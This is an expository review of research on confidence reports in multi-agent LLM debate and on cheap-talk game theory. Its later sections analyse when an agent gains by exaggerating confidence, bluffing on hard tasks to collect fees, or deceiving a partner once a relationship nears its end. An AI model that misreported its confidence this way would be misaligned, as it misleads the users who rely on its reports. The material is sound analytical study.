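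Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found no significant effect of showing agents their teammates' self-reported confidence scores. The teams, mostly of three small models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, solved puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. Showing the scores raised the share of correctly identified characters by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. This result is consistent with no effect, but also with gains as large as those Lin and Hooi found. The agents saw raw scores, which were hard to compare across models. One version of GPT-5-mini was among the most accurate models and the least confident, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was among the least accurate and reported medium confidence, so an agent that took their scores at face value would have given more weight to the less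 accurate model.

### Scores that hardly vary

Recalibration cannot help much when a model gives nearly the same score to everything, because the scores then contain little information. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that 75% of 24,500 first-round answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were right. The agents' stated confidence averaged 99.45 on right answers and 97.20 on wrong ones. Given the spread of scores within each group, the best linear correction would explain only about 6% of the uncertainty about which answers are right, compared with 19% for A and C.

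How informative an agent's confidence is can also depend on its role. Keramati and colleagues had one agent argue for the score that an essay deserved and another criticise the argument. Token probabilities identified critical failures in the first agent's reasoning with an AUROC of 0.804, but the AUROC for the critic was only 0.634. An agent's confidence may therefore be less informative when it is a critic, even if it was informative when the agent was a proposer.

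When peers' confidence scores are uninformative, an agent can ignore them and use the peers' track records instead. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), an agent looks up similar past debates and checks how often each peer was right in them. It marks a peer's answer as high confidence if that peer was right often enough.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to improve both the confidence reports and how agents use them. They start from a result by Choi, Zhu and Li about debates between copies of one model. Each agent's belief is like an urn of balls, with one colour per answer, and the agent adds a ball for every answer it hears. Suppose six of an agent's ten balls stand for the right answer, and its peers are also right 60% of the time. After hearing one answer, the agent has 7 right balls out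 of 11 with probability 0.6, and 6 out of 11 with probability 0.4. The expected share of right balls is still exactly 60%, so discussion changes individual beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth on average.

The size of each new ball can also depend on the peer's confidence. If peers state 90% whenever they are right and 50% whenever they are wrong, and the agent adds 0.9 or 0.5 of a ball accordingly, its average belief in the right answer rises to 60.8%. If they state 99% and 80% instead, it rises to 60.4%. If they always state the same number, it stays at 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average belief rises whenever confidence is positively correlated with being right. This condition requires confidence to be informative but not to be calibrated. They acknowledge that the urn model simplifies how language models revise their answers. The model also assumes that agents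 weight each peer's answer by its stated confidence, which real models may not do.

They therefore trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to state confidence from 0 to 10. The reward for an answer was proportional to

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the stated score converted to a probability. This is a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 if it states 0.7 and −0.76 if it states 0.9. Training worked poorly on easy questions, where the models were usually right with a score of 10 and had little to learn from, so Zhu and colleagues switched to questions that the models got right about half the time. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama, while accuracy rose by only about a point. The untrained scores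 had been close to uninformative, and training made them considerably more useful. They still had an expected calibration error of about 0.15.

In the second stage, the models saw other agents' answers and scores and revised their own. The reward now gave a weight of 10 to a right answer and 3 to the confidence reward above. The agents soon stopped engaging with each other's reasoning or confidence and wrote only a final answer. The reward did not require them to do more. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". This encourages agents to refer to each other, but an agent can write "I agree" without considering another agent's reasoning or confidence.

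Zhu and colleagues then ran debates among five copies of a model. Ordinary debate did worse than a majority vote over the first answers on four of six benchmarks with Qwen and five of six with Llama. On the four benchmarks used in training, trained agents did about as well as the vote or up to 2 points better. On the two new benchmarks, they did 1.5 to 6 points better. To isolate the effect of confidence, they also trained agents without the confidence reward. When both kinds of agent started from deliberately varied answers, those trained with the reward were more accurate by an average of 2 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. Most of the improvement over ordinary debate therefore came from the rest of the training and the varied starting answers.

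These gains do not show whether the agents learned to weight the scores properly, since the scores also became more informative. Shuffling the scores among the agents would test this directly, because accuracy should fall if the agents rely on them.

### Leaving the weights to a formula

A designer can also use a confidence-weighted vote, so that the agents don't have to decide how to weight each other's answers. ReConcile, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), rescales each agent's stated confidence and picks the answer with the highest total. *MARGIN* (2026) also adds up recalibrated scores, and adjusts each agent's correction while the system runs.

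Adding up agents' confidence in their chosen answers can give even perfectly calibrated reports the wrong weight. Suppose one agent is 95% sure of the first of two possible answers, and two others are each 70% sure of the second. The second answer wins by 1.40 to 0.95. But if the agents have independent evidence, the first agent's report gives odds of 19 to 1 for the first answer, and the other two reports together give odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4 to 1 for the second, so the first answer has a 78% chance of being right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weight for an agent with accuracy x on a question with K options, which is log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). With two options, this is the logarithm of the odds that the agent is right.

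Simple weights can still improve on an unweighted vote. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by verbal confidence beat a majority vote, and weighting them by scores from 0 to 10 worked better still. The gain depends on how informative the scores are. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models that were almost equally accurate on single answers but had learned confidence differently. Some gained much more from weighted voting than others, and those that gained little had uninformative scores.

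Elahi and colleagues looked for the best way to combine two agents' confidence after a single round of debate. Their method accepts an agent's revised answer only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a threshold learned from other questions. It then adds the two agents' log-odds if they agree and subtracts them if they don't. Because agents that have read each other's reasoning no longer have independent evidence, the method multiplies the result by a discount factor, which also comes from other questions. The median factor was 0.65. With that factor, two agents that agree at 80% confidence each would reach a combined 86%, compared with 94% without it. The discount roughly halved expected calibration error and left the ranking of answers almost unchanged.

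Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models and reran Lin and Hooi's method. The table shows the percentage-point change in F1, a measure of accuracy, relative to the better model of each pair working alone. The last two columns use self-reported confidence.

| Task | Debate without scores | Lin and Hooi's method | Gate and log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | −4.8 | −5.3 | +0.5 |
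| Stance detection (VAST) | −6.0 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Stance detection (EZStance) | −8.2 | −7.3 | −0.9 |
| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.3 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| College-level MMLU | +4.4 | +4.4 | +3.4 |

Showing agents each other's scores changed the results by less than a point on every task, and the losses on four of the five tasks remained. The formula avoided most of these losses using the same kind of self-reported scores, so the scores contained useful information that the debating agents didn't use. However, the formula can also return to a first answer that an agent gave up during the debate, an advantage unrelated to weights.

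### Yielding without evidence

Agents may also change their answers simply because others disagree with them, regardless of the evidence. In puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

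An agent is sometimes right to go along with a majority. If three equally good agents err independently, the outnumbered one should usually give way. But copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so a second vote adds little. An agent may also change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates these effects in 5,200 cases. In 1,923 of them, the agent changed its answer without any influence from peers. In 960, it kept its answer when asked again but adopted its peers' answer after seeing only that answer. In another 487, it switched only after seeing their reasons. Average stated confidence was 96.4 for agents that changed their answer on their own, 96.7 for those that followed a bare answer, and 97.4 for those that stood firm, so the scores barely helped predict which agents would yield.

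An agent that gives in to its peers has not necessarily changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had scripted peers unanimously give a wrong answer to questions that require an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Familia is in, and then examined the models' internal activations. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented their original intermediate fact alongside the one behind their peers' answer. This doesn't prove that they still believed it, but it suggests that counting votes after a debate can overstate how much the agents agree.

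*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes such yielding largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings and, the paper argues, discourages confrontation and dissent. But in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents abandoned right answers for wrong ones just as often when told to value correctness over agreement. The habit may be too strong for a prompt to break, or the agents may fail to recognise bad arguments. Making them more stubborn would not help them recognise bad arguments and could do harm, because, as *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) points out, a readiness to yield also helps agents adopt correct answers from others.

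Newer models don't always change their positions so easily. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 opinion questions. Each turn came with an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile, so one debate could mix all three tones. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the models involved. When told to be hostile, they did so in 10% to 19%. In 92% to 97% of comparisons, the models ended with the option they had started with. The instructed tone affected what they said about each other's arguments far more than their positions.

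Opinion questions have no right answer, though, and Qian's agents did not exchange confidence scores. Lin and Hooi, Wu and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues tested agents that did, but all were models released by 2025, and many were small. Their results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 give each other more informative scores or use them better.

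## Cheap talk when speaker and listener want different things

Agents that solve a problem together gain nothing by misleading each other. Suppose instead that the agent that read the payment system's logs gains if its partner trusts its explanation a little more than is warranted. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can still convey by cheap talk. In the best-known version of their model, the speaker privately knows a number ω, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here ω is the probability that the speaker's answer is right, assuming its private confidence is calibrated. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses a, the probability on which it acts. The listener's payoff is −(a − ω)² and the speaker's is −(a − ω − b)², so the listener wants a to equal ω, while the speaker wants it to equal ω + b.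 Both know the bias b, which measures how far their interests diverge.

Squared payoffs suit confidence reports well. If a listener acts on probability a when the true probability is ω, its expected Brier score is (a − ω)² + ω(1 − ω), and its choice of a affects only the first term.

### Why exact numbers do not survive

Suppose b is 0.12 and the speaker is privately 70% sure. The speaker wants the listener to act on 82%, so it tells a naive listener "82%". A sophisticated listener subtracts 12 points, just as it would correct speaker C's numbers. The speaker then does better by saying "94%", and if the listener learns to subtract 24 points, the speaker has a reason to add 36. No fixed exaggeration can be an equilibrium, because once the listener corrects for it, the speaker wants to add another 12 points.

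Coarser messages can survive. Suppose the speaker says "low" when ω is below some cut t, and "high" when it is above. A listener that hears "low" acts on the average of the values from 0 to t, which is t/2, and one that hears "high" acts on (1 + t)/2. A speaker exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise speakers just to one side of it would switch. Its payoff depends only on the distance between a and its target, t + b, so the target must lie halfway between the listener's two actions:

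t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.12, the speaker says "low" if it is less than 26% sure and "high" if it is more than 26% sure. The listener acts on 13% confidence after "low" and 63% after "high". A speaker that is 20% sure wants the listener to act on 32%, which is 19 points from 13% and 31 points from 63%, so it says "low". A speaker that is 30% sure wants the listener to act on 42%, which is 29 points from 13% and 21 points from 63%, so it says "high". A speaker that is certain also says "high".

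The same condition applies at every cut when there are more messages. For three neighbouring cuts t₀, t₁ and t₂, the listener acts on (t₀ + t₁)/2 after the lower message and (t₁ + t₂)/2 after the higher one. A speaker at t₁ is indifferent if

t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4, or t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. A speaker just below a cut wants to seem somewhat more confident than it is. The only reason it doesn't send the next message up is that doing so would make it seem far more confident than it wants to.

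The rule also limits the number of intervals. If the first has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With b = 0.12, this expression is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two. With b = 0.04, it is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so there can be at most four. When there are four, the first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01.

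| Bias | Speaker's private confidence | Probability on which the listener acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0–26% | 13% |
| 0.12 | 26–100% | 63% |
| 0.04 | 0–1% | 0.5% |
| 0.04 | 1–18% | 9.5% |
| 0.04 | 18–51% | 34.5% |
| 0.04 | 51–100% | 75.5% |

With a bias of 4 points, a speaker that is 55% sure sends the same message as one that is certain. The intervals that share a message are widest at the top of the scale, where a listener deciding whether to defer most needs detail. With a bias of 25 points or more (b ≥ 0.25), the scale can't be divided into even two intervals, and the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information about the speaker's confidence.

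The formula gives the maximum number of intervals but doesn't predict how many will occur, because equilibria with fewer intervals always exist too, down to babbling. Crawford and Sobel prove under more general assumptions that every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals. If the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the listener does better the closer the speaker's preferences are to the listener's. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof of the interval result and supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds.

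The listener's loss can be measured by resolution, which would be 1/12, or 0.083, in this model if reports were exact. The best equilibrium keeps 84% of that when b = 0.04 and 58% when b = 0.12. The speaker loses too. A sophisticated listener's a equals ω on average, so the speaker can't raise the overall level of trust in its answers. Its expected loss is b² plus the listener's expected squared error. With b = 0.12, that is 0.0144 + 0.0352 = 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if the listener knew ω exactly. Before learning ω, the speaker would therefore prefer to commit to exact reports, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so. Repeated dealings or penalties for false statements can sometimes make that commitment possible.

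### When every speaker wants to be believed as much as possible

A speaker with b = 0.12 that is 20% sure wants the listener to think it is 32% sure. Its messages are credible because it doesn't want to seem 90% sure. A speaker that earns a fee whenever the listener adopts its answer has no such limit and wants a to be as high as possible, whatever ω is.

Suppose such a speaker has two messages in use, one that leads the listener to act on a probability of 80% and another that leads it to act on 40%. Every speaker would send the first, even one that is privately only 10% sure. Nobody would send the second, so it couldn't be in use. All messages in use must therefore lead the listener to the same probability, which is the speaker's overall accuracy (50% here). Barton (2022) makes the same argument in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* for any speaker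 that always prefers higher actions.

The resolution is then zero, regardless of the speaker's expertise. If an agent wants the listener to believe every answer, its confidence conveys no more when it knows which answers are wrong than when it is guessing.

### Claims that compare two answers

This result concerns one claim at a time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a speaker with the same unlimited wish to be believed can say something credible when it knows about two or more things.

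Suppose the log reader has given two answers, A and B, to unrelated questions. Its confidence in each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and it wants the listener to believe both as much as possible. It says only "I am surer of A than of B" or the reverse. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the listener gives the favoured answer a 67% chance of being right and the other 33%. Raising the listener's belief in one answer therefore lowers it in the other, and the two probabilities add up to 100% whichever answer the log reader favours. The log reader gains nothing by lying, so telling the truth is an equilibrium.

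This comparison gives a third of the resolution of exact reports on both answers. Longer rankings give more. If the speaker ranks ten answers, the listener acts on 1/11 for the lowest, 2/11 for the next and so on up to 10/11. The total is the same for every ranking, so the speaker again has no reason to lie, and the listener gets 82% of the resolution of exact reports. The speaker cannot credibly convey how good its answers are overall, so even if all ten are poor, the listener still acts on 10/11 for the top one.

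Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an informative equilibrium exists even when the speaker cares more about one claim than another. In their main example, a news network gains four times as much from making one political scandal look serious as from another. Suppose the log reader likewise wants to maximise four times the listener's probability for A plus its probability for B. Saying "I am surer of A" would then give it a payoff of 4 × 0.67 + 0.33 ≈ 3, and saying "I am surer of B" only about 2, so the log reader would always claim to be surer of A.

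The remedy is to make it easier to put B forward. The speaker does so whenever its confidence in B is more than 0.36 times its confidence in A, with both measured from 50%. For example, it puts B forward when it is 90% sure of A and 70% sure of B. When the speaker puts A forward, the listener's confidence rises only slightly on A, to 56%, and falls to 26% on B. When the speaker puts B forward, the listener's confidence rises to 74% on B and falls to 44% on A. Both messages are worth 2.5 to the speaker, so it has no reason to lie. A listener that knows the stakes therefore discounts praise for A, the answer the speaker cares about more.

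*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) gives a more general rule for speakers whose preferences don't depend on what they know. Such a speaker can earn a given payoff above the babbling payoff in equilibrium exactly when some way of revealing information would guarantee it at least that much after every message. Suppose one of two repairs will work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the log reader knows which it is. The listener buys a repair only if it is at least 60% likely to work. The log reader earns 3 if the listener buys the first repair and 1 if it buys the second. Without communication, the listener buys nothing. Honest reports would guarantee the log reader at least 1, so it can earn 1 in equilibrium. It can't do so by reporting honestly, because if the listener trusted its reports, it would always recommend the first repair. In the equilibrium, it recommends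 the first repair whenever that one works and two thirds of the time when the second one works, so a recommendation of the first repair is right 60% of the time. The listener is then indifferent about buying the first repair and does so one time in three. It always buys the second repair when that one is recommended, so either recommendation earns the log reader 1 on average.

### How fragile these equilibria are

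The equilibria in these examples require the speaker to be exactly indifferent between its messages, so the listener must know the speaker's stakes exactly. Suppose the log reader cares 4.1 times as much about A as about B, but the listener believes the ratio is 4. Putting A forward is then slightly better for the log reader than putting B forward, so it always does so, whatever it knows. If the true ratio were 3.9, it would always put B forward. When the listener knows only that the ratio is between 3.9 and 4.1, nearly all possible speakers strictly prefer one message and send it whatever they know. The listener can then learn something about the speaker's stakes from the message, but nothing about which answer is right. Using a different dividing line doesn't help, because any line leaves speakers indifferent at only one ratio.

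Barton proves that this failure is general when the speaker's preferences do not depend on what it knows and the listener is slightly unsure of those preferences. *Robust Communication* (2025), a later version of Barton's paper, states that such a speaker has no incentive to be honest even in an informative equilibrium.

According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, informative equilibria survive uncertainty about the stakes if there are fewer possible kinds of speaker than claims, or if one kind is much more likely than the rest. They also point out that the gain from lying vanishes as the speaker's preferences approach those the listener assumes. In the example, a log reader with a ratio of 4.1 gains about 0.012 by lying, on a payoff of 2.5, and even a slight preference for truth could outweigh that gain.

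However, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that only some equilibria survive when speakers' preferences depend slightly on the truth and the truth has two possible values. The later version by Kuzmics and colleagues (2025) adds that one of the surviving equilibria always gives the speaker its highest equilibrium payoff. Barton finds that with more than two possible values, concern for the listener can even eliminate communication. In his example, a salesperson can make a sale only if the customer risks a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares about the customer won't encourage that risk, so the only equilibrium left is babbling.

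When a speaker has a stake in the outcome, its ranking of the answers is most informative if it has the same stake in every answer and some small reason to prefer the truth. An agent that earns a commission on only one answer meets neither condition.

### Language models in the speaker's role

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested whether language models behave like Crawford and Sobel's speaker. Each prompt stated ω to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message without an explanation. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. The original experiment made 12,000 calls to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude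 Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. These additions and further tests brought the total to 39,569 calls.

The listener was a statistical procedure, not a person or language model. The researchers fitted it to part of each model's messages and the matching values of ω, then used it to estimate ω from the rest. They sorted the true and estimated values into 20 bands and calculated the mutual information between the two as a share of the maximum. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The resolution column follows from the interval lengths.

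| Bias | Most intervals possible | Share of resolution in the best equilibrium | Share of information in the best equilibrium | Share of information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 68% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the best equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, they conveyed about 4.5 times as many bits. This ratio overstates the gain for a listener that cares about squared error. The best equilibrium at that bias uses two messages, which carry few bits but give 58% of the resolution that perfect reports would, so resolution could rise by a factor of at most 1.7.

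Most reports were ω plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A speaker with a bias of 0.12 and 70% private confidence would say "82%". As with speaker C, a listener that knows the habit can undo this overstatement by subtracting 12 points. The listener's estimate is then ω, and the speaker's loss is b², the same as if it had told the truth. In the experiment, the speakers' median losses were close to b² at every bias.

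A naive listener would do worse. If it adopts any answer reported at 60% or more, it will rightly adopt one reported at 82%, but it will also adopt answers that have only a 48% chance of being right. A listener can do much better even without knowing the speaker's exact bias. Suppose it knows only that the bias is one of the five in the table and that the speaker always adds it. If it subtracts the average bias, 5 points, its estimate will typically be off by about 4.5 points, ignoring the ends of the scale. Its average squared error would be 0.002, compared with 0.016 across the best equilibria for the same five biases.

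Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe the models as more truthful than the theory predicts, but "more informative" would be a better description. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and with a bias of 0.01 nearly all reports included the bias, so models must have added it even when told that honesty was important. A selfish speaker should state ω + b if it expects the listener to take its number at face value. The results therefore fit a model that cares about honesty and leaves its exaggeration easy to see, but they also fit one that expects a naive listener or one that merely reads off its target from the prompt.

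The researchers tested whether the models could play the equilibrium by telling them how many intervals it has, but not where the cuts lie. The four reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, while the other models almost never did. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the cuts of the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. When the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages, and the other reasoning models did so in at most 2%.

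Reasoning models can therefore work out the equilibrium but don't use it unprompted. A model has little reason to withhold information from this particular listener, though Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat the models' behavior as a failure to act strategically. When GPT-5.5 and the other reasoning models switched to intervals at a bias of 0.01, their losses rose because the listener could estimate ω less accurately. A speaker would do better by adding twice the bias to ω when the listener subtracts the bias only once. The models sent a single message and got no feedback, so they had no opportunity to learn this.

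The experiment also shows that the information a listener gets from a message depends on how the listener reads it. In the original four-model run, a procedure that read the stated numbers recovered 0.86 of the information on average across the positive biases. One that represented each message by its general meaning recovered only 0.30, because it didn't capture the numeric value of a string of digits. The researchers' main procedure also misread interval labels. It treated the 7 in "Interval 7" as a value on the same scale as 0.51, the lower end of an interval in another message, so it found only two intervals for GPT-5.5 where a corrected version found six.

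The experiment leaves out most of what makes confidence reports difficult. The prompt supplied ω, so the models never had to judge how sure they were of their own answers. It also described the payoffs, but the models did not receive them as rewards, and a model trained on such rewards might behave differently. A bias of 0.12 is modest, and the experiment did not test the harsher case in which the speaker always wants to be believed as much as possible. It is also unclear whether all the models understood the game. When the researchers asked the original four what each party wanted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 questions correctly, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 and Llama-3.3-70B only one.

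### People and learning algorithms in the same game

In the laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often more than the most informative equilibrium permits. This overcommunication seems especially common when messages have a natural meaning, as "82%" does. Language models may have learned the same tendency from human text. Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may strengthen the tendency, but their experiment doesn't test this.

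Algorithms that start without a language and learn only from payoffs come closer to the theory. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated Crawford and Sobel's game with one reinforcement learner as speaker and another as listener. Neither kept a record of individual rounds, so neither could build a reputation. The pair settled into equilibrium play, and the speaker's messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the messages were about as informative as those in the best or second-best equilibrium.

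In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the speaker learn. Their speaker uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message at each value of ω. The speaker favours messages with high estimates but occasionally tries one at random. The listener always knows the speaker's current habits and chooses the best response to them, without trying to influence what the speaker learns.

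When the speaker and listener shared the same aims, the speaker learned to communicate even if it began by babbling. If one message happens to be slightly more common at a particular ω, the listener responds to it by shifting its action slightly towards that value. This benefits the speaker, so it sends the message more often at that ω, and the association gradually becomes a convention. In 1,000 simulations with 21 possible values of ω, speakers that started by babbling ended with 98% to 99.5% of the resolution of exact reports.

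They never reached 100%, even when they started with exact reports, because of their own random trials. Suppose a speaker sends a random message one time in ten and otherwise states its true confidence. A listener that hears "90%" has to allow for the chance that the message was random, so it acts on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. The speaker can bring the listener to about 90% by saying "95%". A speaker can therefore learn to exaggerate without any conflict of interest, because the listener doesn't fully trust its messages. At the ends of the scale there is no room to exaggerate further, so neighbouring values end up with the same message.

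When the speaker wanted higher actions than the listener, Calvano and colleagues found that no set of habits was stable, not even Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In their simulations, the speaker sent the same message for all values of ω above some threshold. Below it, the speaker came close to giving every value its own message, but kept switching to the message for the next value up. Each time, the listener reinterpreted the messages and the speaker shifted them again. Both earned more than in the best equilibrium, because the listener always knew what the current messages meant and most of them still stood for a narrow range of ω.

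In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the speaker and listener both learned, and their messages became about as informative as the theory allows. Calvano and colleagues' more informative cycles depend on a listener that keeps up with the speaker, though they show that their results also hold when the listener learns faster than the speaker. Both sets of simulations use simple learners with small vocabularies, so they are weak evidence about how language models would behave if trained in this game.

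## Reputation in repeated dealings

A speaker that sends one message to a stranger loses nothing if the message later proves false. But if the two agents will work together again, a speaker that falsely claims 90% confidence can lose influence over later decisions. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled people who must decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they don't know. People can show that they are reliable only through their conduct, so they benefit from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. But Sobel also describes situations in which they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

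Suppose the agent that reads the payment system's logs earns 1 in every round its partner trusts it. It could earn 5 in a single round by misleading the partner, which would then never trust it again. If the chance of another round after each one is 90%, honesty earns an expected 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the log reader stays honest. If the chance is 70%, honesty earns an expected 3.3, so the log reader deceives its partner at once. A clean record therefore gives the least protection when the relationship is about to end or the stakes are unusually high.

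The speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model would like to commit to exact reports. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) found that concern for future credibility can earn a speaker as much as a binding commitment only if the best strategy to commit to is honest. That condition fails for many speakers that earn a fee whenever the listener adopts an answer. Suppose half of a speaker's answers have a 90% chance of being right, the other half have a 20% chance, and the listener adopts any answer that is at least 60% likely to be right. Honest reports would get half of the answers adopted. If the speaker could instead commit to praising all the good answers and three quarters of the poor ones, the praised answers would be right 60% of the time, so the listener would adopt all of them, or 87.5% of the speaker's answers.

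### The wish to look well informed

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who only wants to look well informed usually won't tell the truth, even with no stake in the listener's decision. In the paper's model, an evaluator hears the expert's report, later learns the truth, and compares the two to judge how good the expert's information is.

Suppose half of all log readers are good and half are poor. A good one's logs point to the right cause 90% of the time, and a poor one's 50%. A log reader doesn't know which kind it is, so it expects its logs to be right 70% of the time. If the evaluator assumes that log readers report what their logs show, a correct report raises the probability that this one is good from 50% to 64%, and a wrong report lowers it to 17%. A log reader that wants to be thought good will therefore name whichever cause is more likely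 given everything it knows.

If 80% of failures are network faults and the logs point to a database update, the update is still only 37% likely to be the cause. The log reader therefore does better by naming the network fault. It would do so whatever its logs showed, so its report conveys nothing about them. A partner with its own evidence would have wanted to know about the logs, which cut the odds of a network fault from 4:1 to 1.7:1. If only 60% of failures were network faults, the same logs would make the update 61% likely to be the cause, and the log reader would report it. In this example, the log reader reports truthfully as long as neither cause accounts for more than 70% of failures.

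Most evidence comes in degrees, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is then impossible except in special cases. The signal that an expert would need to claim to get the best verdict on average is rarely the one the expert saw. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone expected, because evaluators tend to attribute extreme predictions to noise. Experts still convey some information, but in coarser messages. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) shows that in a closely related model, the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, which convey the direction of the expert's information but not its intensity. The log reader could credibly say that the logs point to an update, but not how strongly.

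A listener who understands the expert's incentives can draw conclusions that are right on average, so the expert's reports can be calibrated but less informative than its beliefs. If the expert values reputation in proportion to its perceived ability, it doesn't gain on average from reporting less than it knows.

The distortion can also go the other way. If experts know how able they are, and the evaluator expects them to state their conclusions instead of their raw evidence, they want to exaggerate. More able experts hold more extreme beliefs, so an extreme statement suggests ability. An agent that states a probability is in much the same position if it has some idea of its own ability.

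### When confidence decides who does the work

The agent in *The Confidence Game* earns a fee for each task the user delegates to it, whether or not it succeeds. It also has a reputation to protect, because the user is unsure of both its honesty and its ability. Honest agents always report their true chance of success, while strategic ones report whatever brings in the most fees over two rounds. Able agents draw easy tasks more often than less able ones.

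Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 for an attempt that may fail. An attempt with success probability p is worth p − 0.1 to her, so she should delegate if p is above 0.6. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and can report only "high" or "low" confidence.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after a "high" report, every strategic agent sends one. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and half of all agents are honest. Agents then report "high" on all 60 easy tasks and on the 20 hard tasks that strategic agents hold. Of these 80 tasks, 54 easy ones and 4 hard ones succeed, or 72.5%, so the user delegates even though she knows that every strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks.

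In this case, enough tasks are easy that she would delegate without any report, with a 62% chance of success. When fewer tasks are easy, she needs more honest agents before she can act on a "high" report.

| Easy tasks | Honest agents needed for the user to act on "high" |
|---|---|
| 60% | none |
| 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% |

With fewer honest agents than this, she does every task herself in the last round.

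### Bluffing with a reputation at stake

Even with the prospect of a second fee, honest reporting by strategic agents in the first round is not an equilibrium. If they did report honestly, a "high" report would always mean an easy task, and every agent has the same one-in-ten chance of failing an easy task. The user would therefore learn nothing about the agent from a failure, so a strategic agent with a hard task could bluff, collect the fee and lose no trust. The proof assumes only that the two parties don't settle for a last round that is needlessly bad for both.

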